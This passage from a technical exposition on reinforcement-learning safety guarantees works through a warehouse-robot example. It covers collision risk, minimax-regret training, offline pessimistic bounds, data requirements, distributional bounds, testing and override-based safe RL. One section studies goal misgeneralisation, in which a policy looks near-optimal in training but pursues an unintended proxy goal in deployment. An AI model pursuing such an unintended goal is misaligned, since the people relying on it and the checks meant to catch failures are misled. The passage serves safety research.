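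The factor w also accounts only for changes in how episodes begin. If people at the new site walk faster or the floor is slippery, p(x) itself changes and the inequality no longer applies.

### Repeated episodes

A warehouse runs its robot thousands of times. If each episode has a collision probability of p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one collision in N episodes is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

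The corner-cutting robot collides in 1% of episodes, so its chance of at least one collision in 100 episodes is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance would be 39% at the simple rule's 0.5% per episode. For the robot that hits only people who start in the aisle, the chance over 100 episodes is 9.5% at its first site and 99.4% at the new one. To keep the chance of any collision in 10,000 episodes below 1%, the probability per episode must be at most about one in a million. With L = 100, the simple rule then requires a gap of at most 0.0001.

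Without independence, the chance of at least one collision in N episodes is still at most N · p, but the average may not show where the collisions happen. Suppose a company has 1,000 sites, and somebody is always standing in the aisle at one of them and never at the rest. The average over sites is again 0.1% per episode. A site picked at random has a 0.1% chance of any collision in 100 episodes, compared with 9.5% under independence, but the site with the person in the aisle has a collision in every episode.

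### Near-optimal returns with the wrong goal

A policy may look competent even while it fails in rare situations. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy keeps its abilities in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing a goal its designer didn't intend. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a policy with a small average gap can still fail in this way.

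The environments consist of many levels. A level fixes details like the walls of a maze and the positions of objects, so it serves as a start state here, and the policy can see which level it is in. The designer's reward is the true goal. A proxy goal is another reward that usually leads to the same behaviour. For instance, a mouse is rewarded for finding cheese, but the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to the corner works almost as well.

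In most levels, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. A distinguishing level is one where some policy that is best for the proxy goal loses more than an amount C of true return. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels. Returns range from 0 to 1.

Their Theorem 1 shows that if α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the best expected return in training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and falls short of the best true return there by more than βC. The proof constructs a policy that does what is best for the proxy goal in every level, and does so in a way that loses more than C of the true return in distinguishing levels. It loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, and therefore at most ε. In deployment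 it loses more than C in a share β of levels. For example, if α = ε = 1%, C = 0.9 and every deployment level is distinguishing, a policy within 1% of optimal in training loses over 90% of the possible range in deployment.

The same arithmetic explains how the robot could ignore the person in the aisle. Its returns range from −100 to 10, so a gap of 0.5 becomes 0.5/110 ≈ 0.0045 when returns are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The theorem therefore applies whenever the distinguishing situations make up no more than 0.45% of training. It proves only that a misgeneralising policy exists among the near-optimal ones, not that training will find it.

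### Limiting the worst case instead of the average

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different training objective, minimax expected regret. A policy's regret in a level is the best expected return any policy could achieve there, minus the policy's own. An adversary chooses levels where the policy's regret is high, and the policy is trained to make its highest regret as low as possible.

An adversary that chooses training levels does better to look for high regret than for low return. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret is highest in levels that are hard but solvable. Easy levels produce little regret because the policy succeeds, and unsolvable levels produce none because even the best policy fails. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that looked for low returns, about 80% of the levels it collected in one game were unsolvable under most training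 mixtures, and the resulting policies did badly even in ordinary levels.

Theorem 2 states that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its gap to the optimum is at most ε under every distribution over the same set of levels. A policy that sees which level it is in can be optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The policy's regret is then at most ε in each level and in any average over levels. If the adversary only finds levels whose regret is within δ of the maximum, the bound becomes ε + δ. Conversely, a policy within ε of optimal under every distribution has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

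Bounding the worst-case regret over start states removes the division by μ(x). If the warehouse robot's worst-case regret is 0.5 and the simple rule's conditions hold from each start state, the robot collides in at most 0.5% of episodes that begin with a person in the aisle, however rare those episodes were in training. The same bound holds for any mix of start states, but the risk of a collision still accumulates over repeated episodes.

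### Three maze experiments

To see whether real training behaves like this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games in which a mouse moves through a 13 × 13 maze. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the trained policies only on distinguishing levels.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share at which ordinary training succeeded |
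|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese placed elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

Ordinary training here means domain randomisation, which draws levels from a fixed distribution. At shares below those in the table, the mice still moved capably but went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use.

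The experiment compared this with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them. ACCEL does the same and also makes small edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, no edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Each method ran with two measures of regret. The practical one takes the highest return the mouse has achieved in a level and subtracts its current average return there. The exact one uses a graph search to compute the best possible return, which is feasible only because the mazes are simple.

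In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. Ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three games at every non-zero share, down to 1 level in 100,000. The methods succeeded because they found the distinguishing levels and replayed them far more often than their share of the levels. As these levels became rarer, the weaker methods found too few of them, and the mouse again pursued the wrong goal.

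In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels there contain few chests, so a mouse rarely achieves a high return by chance. The highest recorded return is then lower than the highest possible return, which makes the estimated regret too low. This error affected ACCEL even more than level replay, apparently because ACCEL has greater freedom to fill its store with edited levels.

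In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse's input displayed the dish in six layers and the cheese in one. When the dish also had only one layer, all methods, including ordinary training, were fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Which near-optimal policy training finds therefore depends partly on what is easy to learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this dependence on a larger scale, to find out whether knowing the training procedure is enough to predict how an agent behaves in unfamiliar environments.

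Longer runs helped ordinary training a little. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, it gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. When even fewer were, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

These successes are high average returns over 256 distinguishing levels, which is a weaker result than the low worst-case regret in Theorem 2. Maps of where individual policies found the cheese revealed blind spots, positions where an otherwise successful policy failed. In a warehouse, a blind spot could be an aisle where a person is standing.

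### Objections to minimax regret

Theorem 2 assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in. If it can't, some regret may be unavoidable, and this weakens the guarantee everywhere. Suppose the robot sometimes starts next to a shelf that may hide a person, and its sensors can't detect whether anybody is there. Driving on earns 8 if nobody is there and −92 if somebody is, while standing still earns 0. If the robot drives on with probability q, its regret is 8(1 − q) when nobody is there and 92q when somebody is. The larger of the two is smallest at q = 8%, where both equal 7.36.

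Therefore, no policy can have a worst-case regret below 7.36. A policy within 0.5 of that minimum may have a regret of 7.86 from every other start state, including those where it could see the person and stop. For those states, the bound on the probability of a collision rises from 0.5% to about 7.9%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version, in which the unavoidable regret in the worst levels minus the unavoidable regret in deployment is added to ε.

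Training can also stall, a problem that *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls regret stagnation. In the paper's example, the levels are ordinary mazes and two T-shaped ones. The goal is at the left end of one T-maze and the right end of the other, and the agent can't tell them apart. A correct guess gives a reward of 1 and a wrong guess gives −1, so guessing at random leaves a regret of 1 in each. Regret in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing the T-mazes. The agent has nothing more to learn there, and it never practises on the ordinary mazes.

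Experiments with exact regret confirmed this. In one game, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, and the adversary could hide which lever was correct. The reward was ten times larger when the answer was hidden, so those levels produced the most regret. An agent trained by level replay saw almost only those levels, and it failed even when it was shown the correct lever.

Beukman and colleagues address stagnation by solving a series of games. Once the policy has reached the lowest worst-case regret, they fix its behaviour in the situations that can arise in the levels the adversary chose, then have the adversary choose from the remaining levels. This keeps the original guarantee and can improve, but not worsen, the worst case among the remaining levels. In the lever game, the resulting agent always pulled the correct lever when that lever was visible. However, the method requires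 knowing which observations can occur in which levels, and its guarantee holds only once each game has reached equilibrium. Beukman and colleagues add that stagnation had rarely been a problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well on all levels and partly because practical regret estimates are imperfect.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* defends the objective as a way to reduce the largest shortfall in any environment, rather than to achieve a high average. That is the right goal for someone worried about the aisle, but it helps little when the shelf alone raises the limit to 7.36.

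Learning may also stall because the agent deteriorates. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on physics puzzles for two billion steps. In the most complex puzzles, level replay kept prioritizing levels that the agent could seldom solve. Meanwhile, the network's weights grew, its internal features became less varied, and its value estimates ranked outcomes less accurately. Limiting the size of the weights and changing how the network predicts values raised success rates without changing the rule for choosing levels. The experiments don't establish which of these symptoms causes the stagnation, but the result suggests that some failures of regret-based training can be fixed without replacing the objective.

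The need for reliable regret estimates is harder to avoid, because computing exact regret requires knowing the best policy for every level. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined two common estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task. One didn't correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a level, and correlated slightly with how often the agent already succeeded. The other was so noisy that it prioritized mastered levels alongside useful ones. Training on exact regret did work well in settings simple enough to compute it.

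Rutherford and colleagues instead choose levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so levels the agent solves half the time score highest. Choosing levels this way outperformed regret-based methods in four environments, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses learnability. Rutherford and colleagues test more strictly than usual. They run the agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, pick the few percent where it does worst, run it again on those so that bad luck in the first run doesn't bias the result, and report the average success rate.

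Learnability is the wrong measure, though, for the start state with a person in the aisle. If success means finishing without a collision, a robot that collides every time has a success rate of 0 and a learnability of 0, so training would give that state no priority. The practical estimate of regret from the maze experiments has a similar weakness. If the robot has collided on every attempt, its best return is about as bad as its current average, so the estimated regret is close to zero.

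Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, address rare, hard levels directly. Their example is a maze where a locked door blocks the only route, so the agent must fetch a key first. Their regret estimate is high when an episode's return falls far below the agent's own value estimates. If the robot's value estimate is 8 as it enters the aisle and the episode ends at −92, the estimated regret is about 100. This method found harder levels than the older estimates did and improved every method they combined it with. But an overoptimistic value estimate can also give an unsolvable level a high score, so they set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. That rule would again exclude an aisle where the robot has always collided.

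Theorem 2 covers only the levels available to the adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, and that the reward is correct there. They argue that simulators and learned models of the world can generate a very wide range of situations. In their experiments, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation when its edits could create distinguishing levels, even though the original training distribution contained no such levels. They also expect more capable systems to make better adversaries. But somebody still has to decide what the edits can change. If the simulator never puts a person in the aisle, a worst-case regret of 0.5 in the simulator doesn't bound the regret when a person is there.

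### Guarantees for every start state

Jin and colleagues' bound for pessimistic value iteration holds for every start state simultaneously, so it avoids the averaging without an adversary. Let ε(x) be the bound's value for start state x. If the simple rule's conditions hold from x, then p(x) ≤ ε(x)/L, with no division by μ(x).

The rarity of a start state still matters because it determines how much data there is. In 100,000 recorded episodes, a start state that occurs half the time appears about 50,000 times, while one that occurs once in 10,000 episodes appears only about 10 times. If each state is estimated separately, the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so it is about √5,000, or 71, times as large for the rare state. If the person stays in the aisle, records of later steps are just as scarce. A gap of 0.5 from the common start state would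 then correspond to a gap of about 35 from the rare one, and the bound on the probability of a collision would be 35% instead of 0.5%. With only 10,000 episodes, there is a 37% chance that the data don't contain the rare start state, in which case the bound is useless.

The bound of order d^(3/2) · H²/√K for linear models has the same problem, because its coverage condition applies to each start state. If 10 of 100,000 episodes start in the relevant situation and no others are informative about it, the fraction of the information covered is at most 1/10,000. The bound grows with the inverse square root of this fraction, so it is at least 100 times larger than with full coverage.

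With a linear model, other episodes can provide information about a rare start state if its features are combinations of features that are common in the data. For the aisle, this means assuming that the effect of driving towards a person can be inferred from episodes where the way was clear. If one feature indicates whether a person is ahead, and it is zero in all other episodes, those episodes don't help estimate its effect. The bound for that start state then depends on the 10 episodes that began with a person in the aisle, unless the warehouse deliberately records more.

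## How much data a useful bound needs, and whether a larger penalty helps

Recording more episodes shrinks the gap, but slowly. In the linear-model theorem of Jin and colleagues, the gap is of order d^(3/2) · H²/√K for d features, H steps and K recorded episodes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so a catastrophe can lower the return by at most H. If the simple rule's other conditions hold, dividing the gap by H gives the lowest bound that the theorem can support:

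p ≤ d^(3/2) · H/√K, or equivalently K = d³ · H²/p².

If a small problem has d = 10 and H = 100, the target is one catastrophe in a million episodes, and all constants and logarithms are set to one, the theorem requires 10³ · 10⁴ · 10¹² = 10¹⁹ recorded episodes. A million robots that each completed an episode every minute would take about 19 million years to record them.

### How much of the 10¹⁹ is necessary

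This figure comes from an upper bound on the gap. It is the amount of data at which this theorem could guarantee a risk of at most one in a million. A policy learned from far less data may already be that safe, and other methods may need less data.

Refinements to the theorem can lower or raise the data requirement. If the optimal policy's features occupy only a few directions, d² replaces d³ and the requirement falls from 10¹⁹ to 10¹⁸. Jin and colleagues also describe a version that estimates each step's values from a separate portion of the data. This reduces the penalty factor β from about dH to about √d · H, but leaves only K/H episodes for each estimate. The smaller β lowers the requirement by a factor of d = 10, while splitting the data raises it by a factor of H = 100, so the requirement rises from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰.

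Lower bounds limit how much a better algorithm could reduce the figure. The lower bound of Jin and colleagues matches their upper bound except for a factor of β, which is about 1,000 here. Since K grows with the square of this factor, the worst-case requirement could in principle be a million times smaller, or 10¹³. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) points out that this lower bound is too low by a factor of √d, which would raise 10¹³ to 10¹⁴.

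*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the best possible rate for problems with few states as H³SC∗/ε² episodes, where S is the number of states and C∗ is the coverage ratio of the optimal policy. A problem with 5 states and 2 actions is a linear model with d = 10, one feature for each state–action pair. With perfect coverage (C∗ = 1) and a gap of 100/10⁶ = 0.0001, this problem needs about 5 × 10¹⁴ episodes. The linear theorem therefore requires 20,000 times more data than the problem needs, but even the smaller amount is enormous.

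The square in the denominator is unavoidable for a guarantee that covers every problem of this kind. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with discounted returns, no algorithm can reliably find an ε-optimal policy in the worst case from fewer than about SC∗/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. Halving the gap ε quadruples this minimum.

Expected return includes the task return as well as the catastrophes. If a catastrophe subtracts L = 100 from the return, a probability of one in a million lowers the expected return by only 0.0001. If the task return varies from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 10⁸ episodes to measure one policy's average that precisely. A bound obtained by dividing the gap by L depends on this precision, even though nobody otherwise needs to know the value of a robot's deliveries to four decimal places.

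### Raising the penalty

A larger penalty L may not tighten the bound. It lowers the probability of catastrophe that a given gap in expected return permits, but it also widens the range of possible returns, and in standard theorems the error grows in proportion to that range.

The robot's returns run from −L to 10, a range of L + 10. At L = 100, the gap of 0.5 is about 0.0045 once returns are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Call this the normalised gap, η. If the data and the algorithm stay the same and the theorem again gives η, the gap in the robot's units is η · (L + 10). The corrected bound ε/(L − λ*), with λ* = 50, becomes

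p ≤ η · (L + 10)/(L − 50).

| Loss per collision, L | Range of returns | Gap, ε | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 200 | 210 | 0.95 | 0.64% |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 4.6 | 0.48% |
| 10,000 | 10,010 | 45.5 | 0.46% |

Increasing the penalty L lowers the bound at first because it moves L away from the return given up for safety. Once L is large, L + 10 and L − 50 are nearly equal, and the bound levels off at η, about 0.45%, so no penalty can push it below η.

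Bounding the risk at 0.1% therefore requires a smaller η. With L = 1,000, η would have to be about 0.00094. That is 4.8 times smaller, and reaching it takes about 23 times as much data.

With a larger penalty, the guarantee also ensures less useful work. The comparator's expected return is 8, so once ε exceeds 8, a robot that never moves satisfies the guarantee. With this η, that happens when L exceeds 1,750.

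### Practising on risky inputs

A bandit model of catastrophes has the same difficulty, and suggests a way round it. A learner must choose one of m arms, each of which is a complete policy. An input x, such as a start state, occurs in deployment with probability μ(x). On that input, arm i earns a reward R(x, i) between 0 and b and causes a catastrophe with probability C(x, i). Its net payoff is

R(x, i) − C(x, i)/τ,

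where τ is the risk tolerance, so a catastrophe costs L = 1/τ. For the worst disasters, τ might be as small as 10⁻²⁰. The learner first has a practice phase, in which a simulator or human evaluators reveal rewards and risks without anyone being harmed. It then commits to one arm for deployment.

Suppose that at least one arm never risks a catastrophe, so its average payoff is at least 0. The cruder bound from the robot example then applies, with b as the most that any arm can gain from taking risks. An arm within ε of the best causes a catastrophe with probability at most

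τ · (ε + b).

An ordinary bandit algorithm needs a number of samples of order

m · (b + 1/τ)² · ln(1/δ)/ε²

to find such an arm with confidence 1 − δ, because payoffs range from −1/τ to b. For ten arms, with b = 1, ε = 0.5, τ = 10⁻⁶ and the logarithm set to one, this is about 4 × 10¹³ samples. The resulting bound on the probability of catastrophe is 1.5 in a million.

Trying each arm repeatedly and discarding any that causes a catastrophe would need a number of trials proportional to 1/τ instead of 1/τ². This method needs fewer trials because at least one arm has no risk, so a single catastrophe is enough to rule an arm out.

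The model addresses this by having the learner practise on inputs that are likely to cause a catastrophe. Let qᵢ(x) be the probability that the input was x, given that arm i caused a catastrophe. The learner doesn't know qᵢ, but it has a guess q̂ᵢ that underestimates it by at most a factor of a, so q̂ᵢ(x) ≥ qᵢ(x)/a for every input and arm. The learner then estimates each arm's payoff as follows.

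1. Draw an ordinary input from μ and record the reward.
2. Draw a second input x′ from q̂ᵢ and record the risk of catastrophe on it.
3. Multiply the penalty C(x′, i)/τ by μ(x′)/q̂ᵢ(x′), which corrects for how much more often practice includes that input than deployment does.
4. Cap the result at a · (ε + b) and subtract it from the reward.

The cap doesn't let a dangerous arm pass. By the definition of qᵢ, the weighted penalty on any input equals the arm's true average penalty times the ratio qᵢ/q̂ᵢ, and this ratio is at most a. If the true average penalty is below ε + b, the weighted penalty never reaches the cap, and the estimate is right on average. If the true average penalty is ε + b or more, the capped penalty still averages at least ε + b. The arm's estimated payoff then averages −ε or lower, which is at least ε below the safe arm's, so an algorithm that finds an arm less than ε from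 the best will not choose it.

Payoffs now range only from −a(ε + b) to b, so τ drops out of the sample size, which becomes of order

m · (b + a(ε + b))² · ln(1/δ)/ε².

With a = 10 and the other figures unchanged, about 10,000 samples are enough, instead of 4 × 10¹³. The penalty can now be arbitrarily large without requiring more data.

This saving depends heavily on the guess. With a = 1,000 the requirement is 90 million samples, and at a ≈ 670,000 the saving disappears. Using ordinary inputs as the guess gives the same value of a for an arm whose risk is 1.5 in a million. So a guess helps only if it concentrates practice on the dangerous inputs better than using ordinary inputs would.

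A guess that omits a danger is worse than a vague one. Suppose the warehouse's engineers list blind corners and people in aisles as risky situations but forget people on ladders. A policy that hits only people on ladders will cause no collisions in the risky practice episodes, so its estimated penalty is zero. The assumption must hold for every arm, including policies that fail in unusual ways, and no finite a satisfies it for this policy, so the bound doesn't apply.

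The learner must also know how common each risky input is in deployment. If people stand on ladders 100 times as often as the engineers assume, the estimated penalty for hitting them is 100 times too small. If no arm is free of risk, all the penalties may exceed the cap, and then the estimates no longer reliably rank the arms by safety.

Finally, practice must be harmless. A capable system that could act outside its simulator would make catastrophes during practice real.

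A version of the model drops the separate practice phase and lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks over T steps. At each step, the learner either asks for a check, which reveals the reward and risk but earns nothing, or acts without feedback. The learner can keep both the number of checks and its total regret to about T^(5/6), whatever the risk tolerance. Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 checks in a million steps. To do this, it needs an estimate of how urgently each action requires a check. The estimates must never be too low, and their sum may exceed the ideal total by at most a constant factor. Producing such estimates is much the same problem as guessing the risky inputs.

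### Bounds that depend on the comparator's cost or variance

Some offline guarantees avoid the floor of about 0.45% without needing a list of dangers, because the returns of a comparator without catastrophes vary little, however large the penalty is.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, work with costs, scaled so that the total cost of an episode lies between 0 and 1. For the robot, that cost is (10 − return)/(L + 10). Their algorithm learns the whole probability distribution of the cost instead of only its average:

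- For each candidate policy, it keeps every model of the cost distribution that explains the data nearly as well as the best one, as measured by likelihood.
- From these models, it takes the highest average cost as the policy's pessimistic value.
- It returns the policy whose pessimistic cost is lowest.

With N records for each of the H steps, the gap in expected cost relative to any comparator among the candidate policies is at most

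9H · √(C_c · V_c · ℓ/N) + 30H² · C_c · ℓ/N.

V_c is the comparator's expected cost, C_c is its coverage ratio and ℓ is the logarithm of H times the numbers of candidate policies and models, divided by δ. The bound is called a small-loss bound because the first term vanishes as the comparator's cost approaches zero, leaving a term that shrinks like 1/N instead of 1/√N.

*More Benefits of Being Distributional* (Wang, Oertell and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter result for the same algorithm. Its second-order bound replaces V_c in the first term with the variance of the comparator's total cost, and H² in the other term with H^2.5. For costs between 0 and 1, the variance never exceeds the average and can be far smaller. For example, a comparator whose total cost is 0.5 in every episode has zero variance.

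This helps with rare catastrophes because it limits how much a model can overstate their probability. If n records contain no catastrophe, a model that gives the comparator a probability of catastrophe much larger than 1/n fits them poorly, and the algorithm discards it. The remaining models can overstate the expected loss by only about L/n. Noise in the task return adds a separate error of about σ/√n, where σ is the return's standard deviation, and this error doesn't grow with L. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) gives the general inequality behind this argument. The difference between two distributions' means is at most 6σh + 8h², where σ is the standard deviation of either distribution and h is the Hellinger distance, which measures how easily the distributions can be told apart from data.

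In the robot's units, with all other factors set to one, the second-order gap is

ε = σ/√n + (L + 10)/n.

With n = 10⁶, σ = 1 and L = 100, the gap is 0.0011. Dividing it by L − λ* = 50 gives an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ on the collision probability. The table compares this bound with the small-loss bound and with a range-based bound, whose gap is (L + 10)/√n.

| Loss per collision, L | Range-based bound | Small-loss bound | Second-order bound |
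|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold now lowers the second-order bound about twentyfold, while the range-based bound stays near 10⁻³. The second-order bound also has a floor, but at 1/n instead of 1/√n. Most of the improvement comes before L reaches about σ√n, which is 1,000 here. At L = 10,000, the second-order gap is 0.011, which still guarantees useful work because the robot's expected return is at least 7.98. The range-based gap is 10, which does not rule out a robot that never moves.

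This result depends on learning the distribution. Wang, Kallus and Sun describe a problem with two situations, one of which occurs on average once in n records. With probability at least 10%, the single record of the rare situation favours a wrong model. A learner that minimises squared error then adopts that model and chooses the wrong action in the common situation. It loses at least 1/(32√n), although the best policy's expected cost is at most 1/n. Cross-entropy loss, another common choice, achieves small-loss bounds but not second-order ones.

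#### What the omitted factors do

Setting all other factors to one makes these bounds look better than they are. With the explicit constants in the small-loss bound, H = 100, perfect coverage, a thousand candidate policies, a thousand candidate models and 99% confidence, ℓ is about 23 and the last term alone is about 7 × 10⁶/N. With a million records for each step, that term is far above 1, so the bound is useless. Even if the penalty is large enough to make the first term negligible, reaching a target of one in a million takes about 7 × 10¹² records for each step. Most of this number comes from the factor H². *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) pursues second-order bounds that depend on H only logarithmically, which would remove much of that factor.

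The theorems also assume a stronger form of Bellman completeness, which applies to whole distributions instead of averages. For the robot, the models must therefore be able to represent rare collisions correctly. Searching all the models that fit the data is computationally hard even with few states, so nobody can run the algorithm as written on a large problem.

The experimental support is only indirect. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested a one-step version of the approach on tasks built from house prices, insurance risks and image labels, and it had a lower average loss than two existing methods. The learner in those tasks collects its own data, and the loss from a single mistake is never more than 1, so the results don't show how well the approach handles rare, very large losses.

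In problems with few states, a pessimistic learner can get a similar benefit by making its penalties depend on variance. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) separates the difficulty of such a problem into two factors at each state and action: how much the reward plus the value of the next state varies, and how far the data differ from what the optimal policy would do.

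The two factors can also combine in a single variance. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) studies one-step problems in which the learner multiplies each recorded reward by the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking that action to the recorded policy's. Suppose stopping at a blind corner always earns exactly 8, and the drivers stopped there in 1% of the records. For a policy that always stops, those records count as 800 and all others as 0, so the weighted rewards have a standard deviation of about 80, even though the policy's actual reward never varies.

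### When the comparator has accidents

The advantage disappears if the comparator sometimes incurs the penalty. Suppose the comparator is the human drivers, who earn a task return of 8 and hit someone in 0.3% of episodes. Collisions raise the standard deviation of their return from 1 to about 5.6 when L = 100, and to about 550 when L = 10,000. The σ in the second-order gap therefore grows in proportion to L, as the range does.

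The drivers' expected return is 0.003 · L below that of the best collision-free policy, and this difference also enters the bound. With a million records, the bound on the robot's collision probability is 0.61% at L = 100 and 0.31% at L = 10,000, and it can never fall below the drivers' own collision probability of 0.3%.

Part of the remaining excess comes from the extra variance. If the comparator's probability of catastrophe is p_c, the variance term divided by L approaches √(p_c/n) as L grows. For the drivers this is 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, about 50 times the floor for a collision-free comparator. To keep the floor near 1/n, p_c must be no more than about 1/n, or one in a million here. Unless an engineer can prove that p_c is this low from how the comparator works, the only evidence is a long record of accident-free episodes.

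### Testing the policy directly

If it is possible to run that many episodes of the comparator, it may also be possible to run the learned policy itself, which avoids the gap altogether. Suppose it completes n independent episodes without a catastrophe. If its probability of catastrophe were p, the chance of such a result would be (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This is below 5% once np exceeds ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So, with 95% confidence,

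p ≤ 3/n.

A bound of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 episodes without a catastrophe, and a bound of one in a million takes 3 million. The number of episodes grows with 1/p rather than 1/p² because the test counts catastrophes and doesn't use the task return. The test also requires no comparator, no penalty and no assumption about features or coverage.

A policy must be considerably safer than the bound to be likely to pass such a test. A robot that collides in one episode in 10,000 would average three collisions in 30,000 episodes and have only a 5% chance of none. A robot ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. If the test includes one collision, the 95% bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test would have to be planned with about 47,000 episodes to give the same bound of one in 10,000.

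The policy must also be fixed before the test begins. If engineers test 100 policies that each collide once in 10,000 episodes on average, about five will pass by luck. The same selection effect makes poorly recorded actions look good in offline learning. To cover all 100 candidates with 95% confidence, the 3 must increase to ln(100/0.05), or about 7.6.

Engineers can run fewer tests if they know which situations can lead to a collision. Suppose collisions can happen only in the one episode in 1,000 that starts with a person in the aisle. Then 300 accident-free tests of that situation bound the collision probability there at 1%, and the overall probability at one in 100,000. Getting the same overall bound from random episodes would take 300,000 tests. But as with practising on risky inputs, the smaller set of tests misses any collision that starts some other way.

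A failed test of the warehouse robot may injure someone. Engineers could use dummies or a simulator instead, but the result would apply to the real warehouse only as far as the substitute is faithful. If the probability of a collision in the real warehouse can exceed the simulated probability by at most Δ, the bound becomes 3/n + Δ. With n = 3 million simulated episodes and a Δ of one in 1,000, nearly all of the bound comes from Δ, so running more episodes would hardly lower it.

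## Guarantees that bound the probability of catastrophe directly

Most of the corrections so far were necessary because one number mixes deliveries with collisions. An engineer can instead turn Geibel and Wysotzki's measure of risk into a second return, worth −1 in an episode with a collision and 0 in any other, so its expected value under a policy π is −p(π). If the learned policy's gap in this return is at most ε, then

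p(π̂) ≤ p(π_c) + ε,

with nothing to divide by. In the identity derived earlier, L is now 1 and the task return is always zero, so no policy can gain anything by taking risks. A gap of 0.005 relative to a collision-free comparator means a collision in at most 0.5% of episodes.

The new return doesn't by itself reduce the amount of data needed. Its range is 1, so a theorem that gives a normalised gap of 0.45% bounds the collision probability at 0.45%, which is also the limit that the bound approaches as the collision penalty grows. Small-loss bounds are tighter, because a comparator that never collides has zero cost. The bound is still an average over start states, unless training limits the worst case, as minimax regret does.

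A robot that never moves now scores 0, the highest possible value, so the score doesn't reward doing the task. Engineers therefore have to handle the task return separately. Constrained reinforcement learning maximizes the task return while limiting the expected cost of collisions. Other methods block risky actions or ask a person for help.

### Overriding risky actions

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, start from a backup policy, such as braking to a halt, which is safe from the start of an episode but may earn no reward. For each state and action, they estimate the probability of a catastrophe if the learner takes that action and the backup policy then takes over. The backup policy intervenes when the learner proposes an action whose estimated risk is more than a threshold θ above the risk of letting the backup policy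 act at once.

When a collision is already certain, a limit on risk would block every action, but comparing the two risks blocks none, because no action can raise the risk further. The backup policy therefore doesn't have to be safe everywhere. If θ is zero and the estimates are exact, no step adds to the backup policy's risk, so by the performance difference lemma the whole episode is no riskier than running the backup policy from the start. With braking as the backup, the robot can drive wherever it could still stop in time.

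The learner trains in a modified problem, where proposing an action that triggers the override ends the episode with a penalty. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve this problem. In Theorem 1 the penalty is 1. If the learned policy is within ε of optimal in the modified problem, then even without the override it satisfies

p(π̂) ≤ Q̄₀ + (θ + u)/(1 − γ) + ε.

Q̄₀ is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the start of an episode. The slack u is the largest amount by which any risk estimate falls below the value implied by the estimates one step later. The probability p is discounted, so a catastrophe at step t has weight γ^t. With γ = 0.99, p is the probability of a catastrophe in an episode that has a 1% chance of ending after each step.

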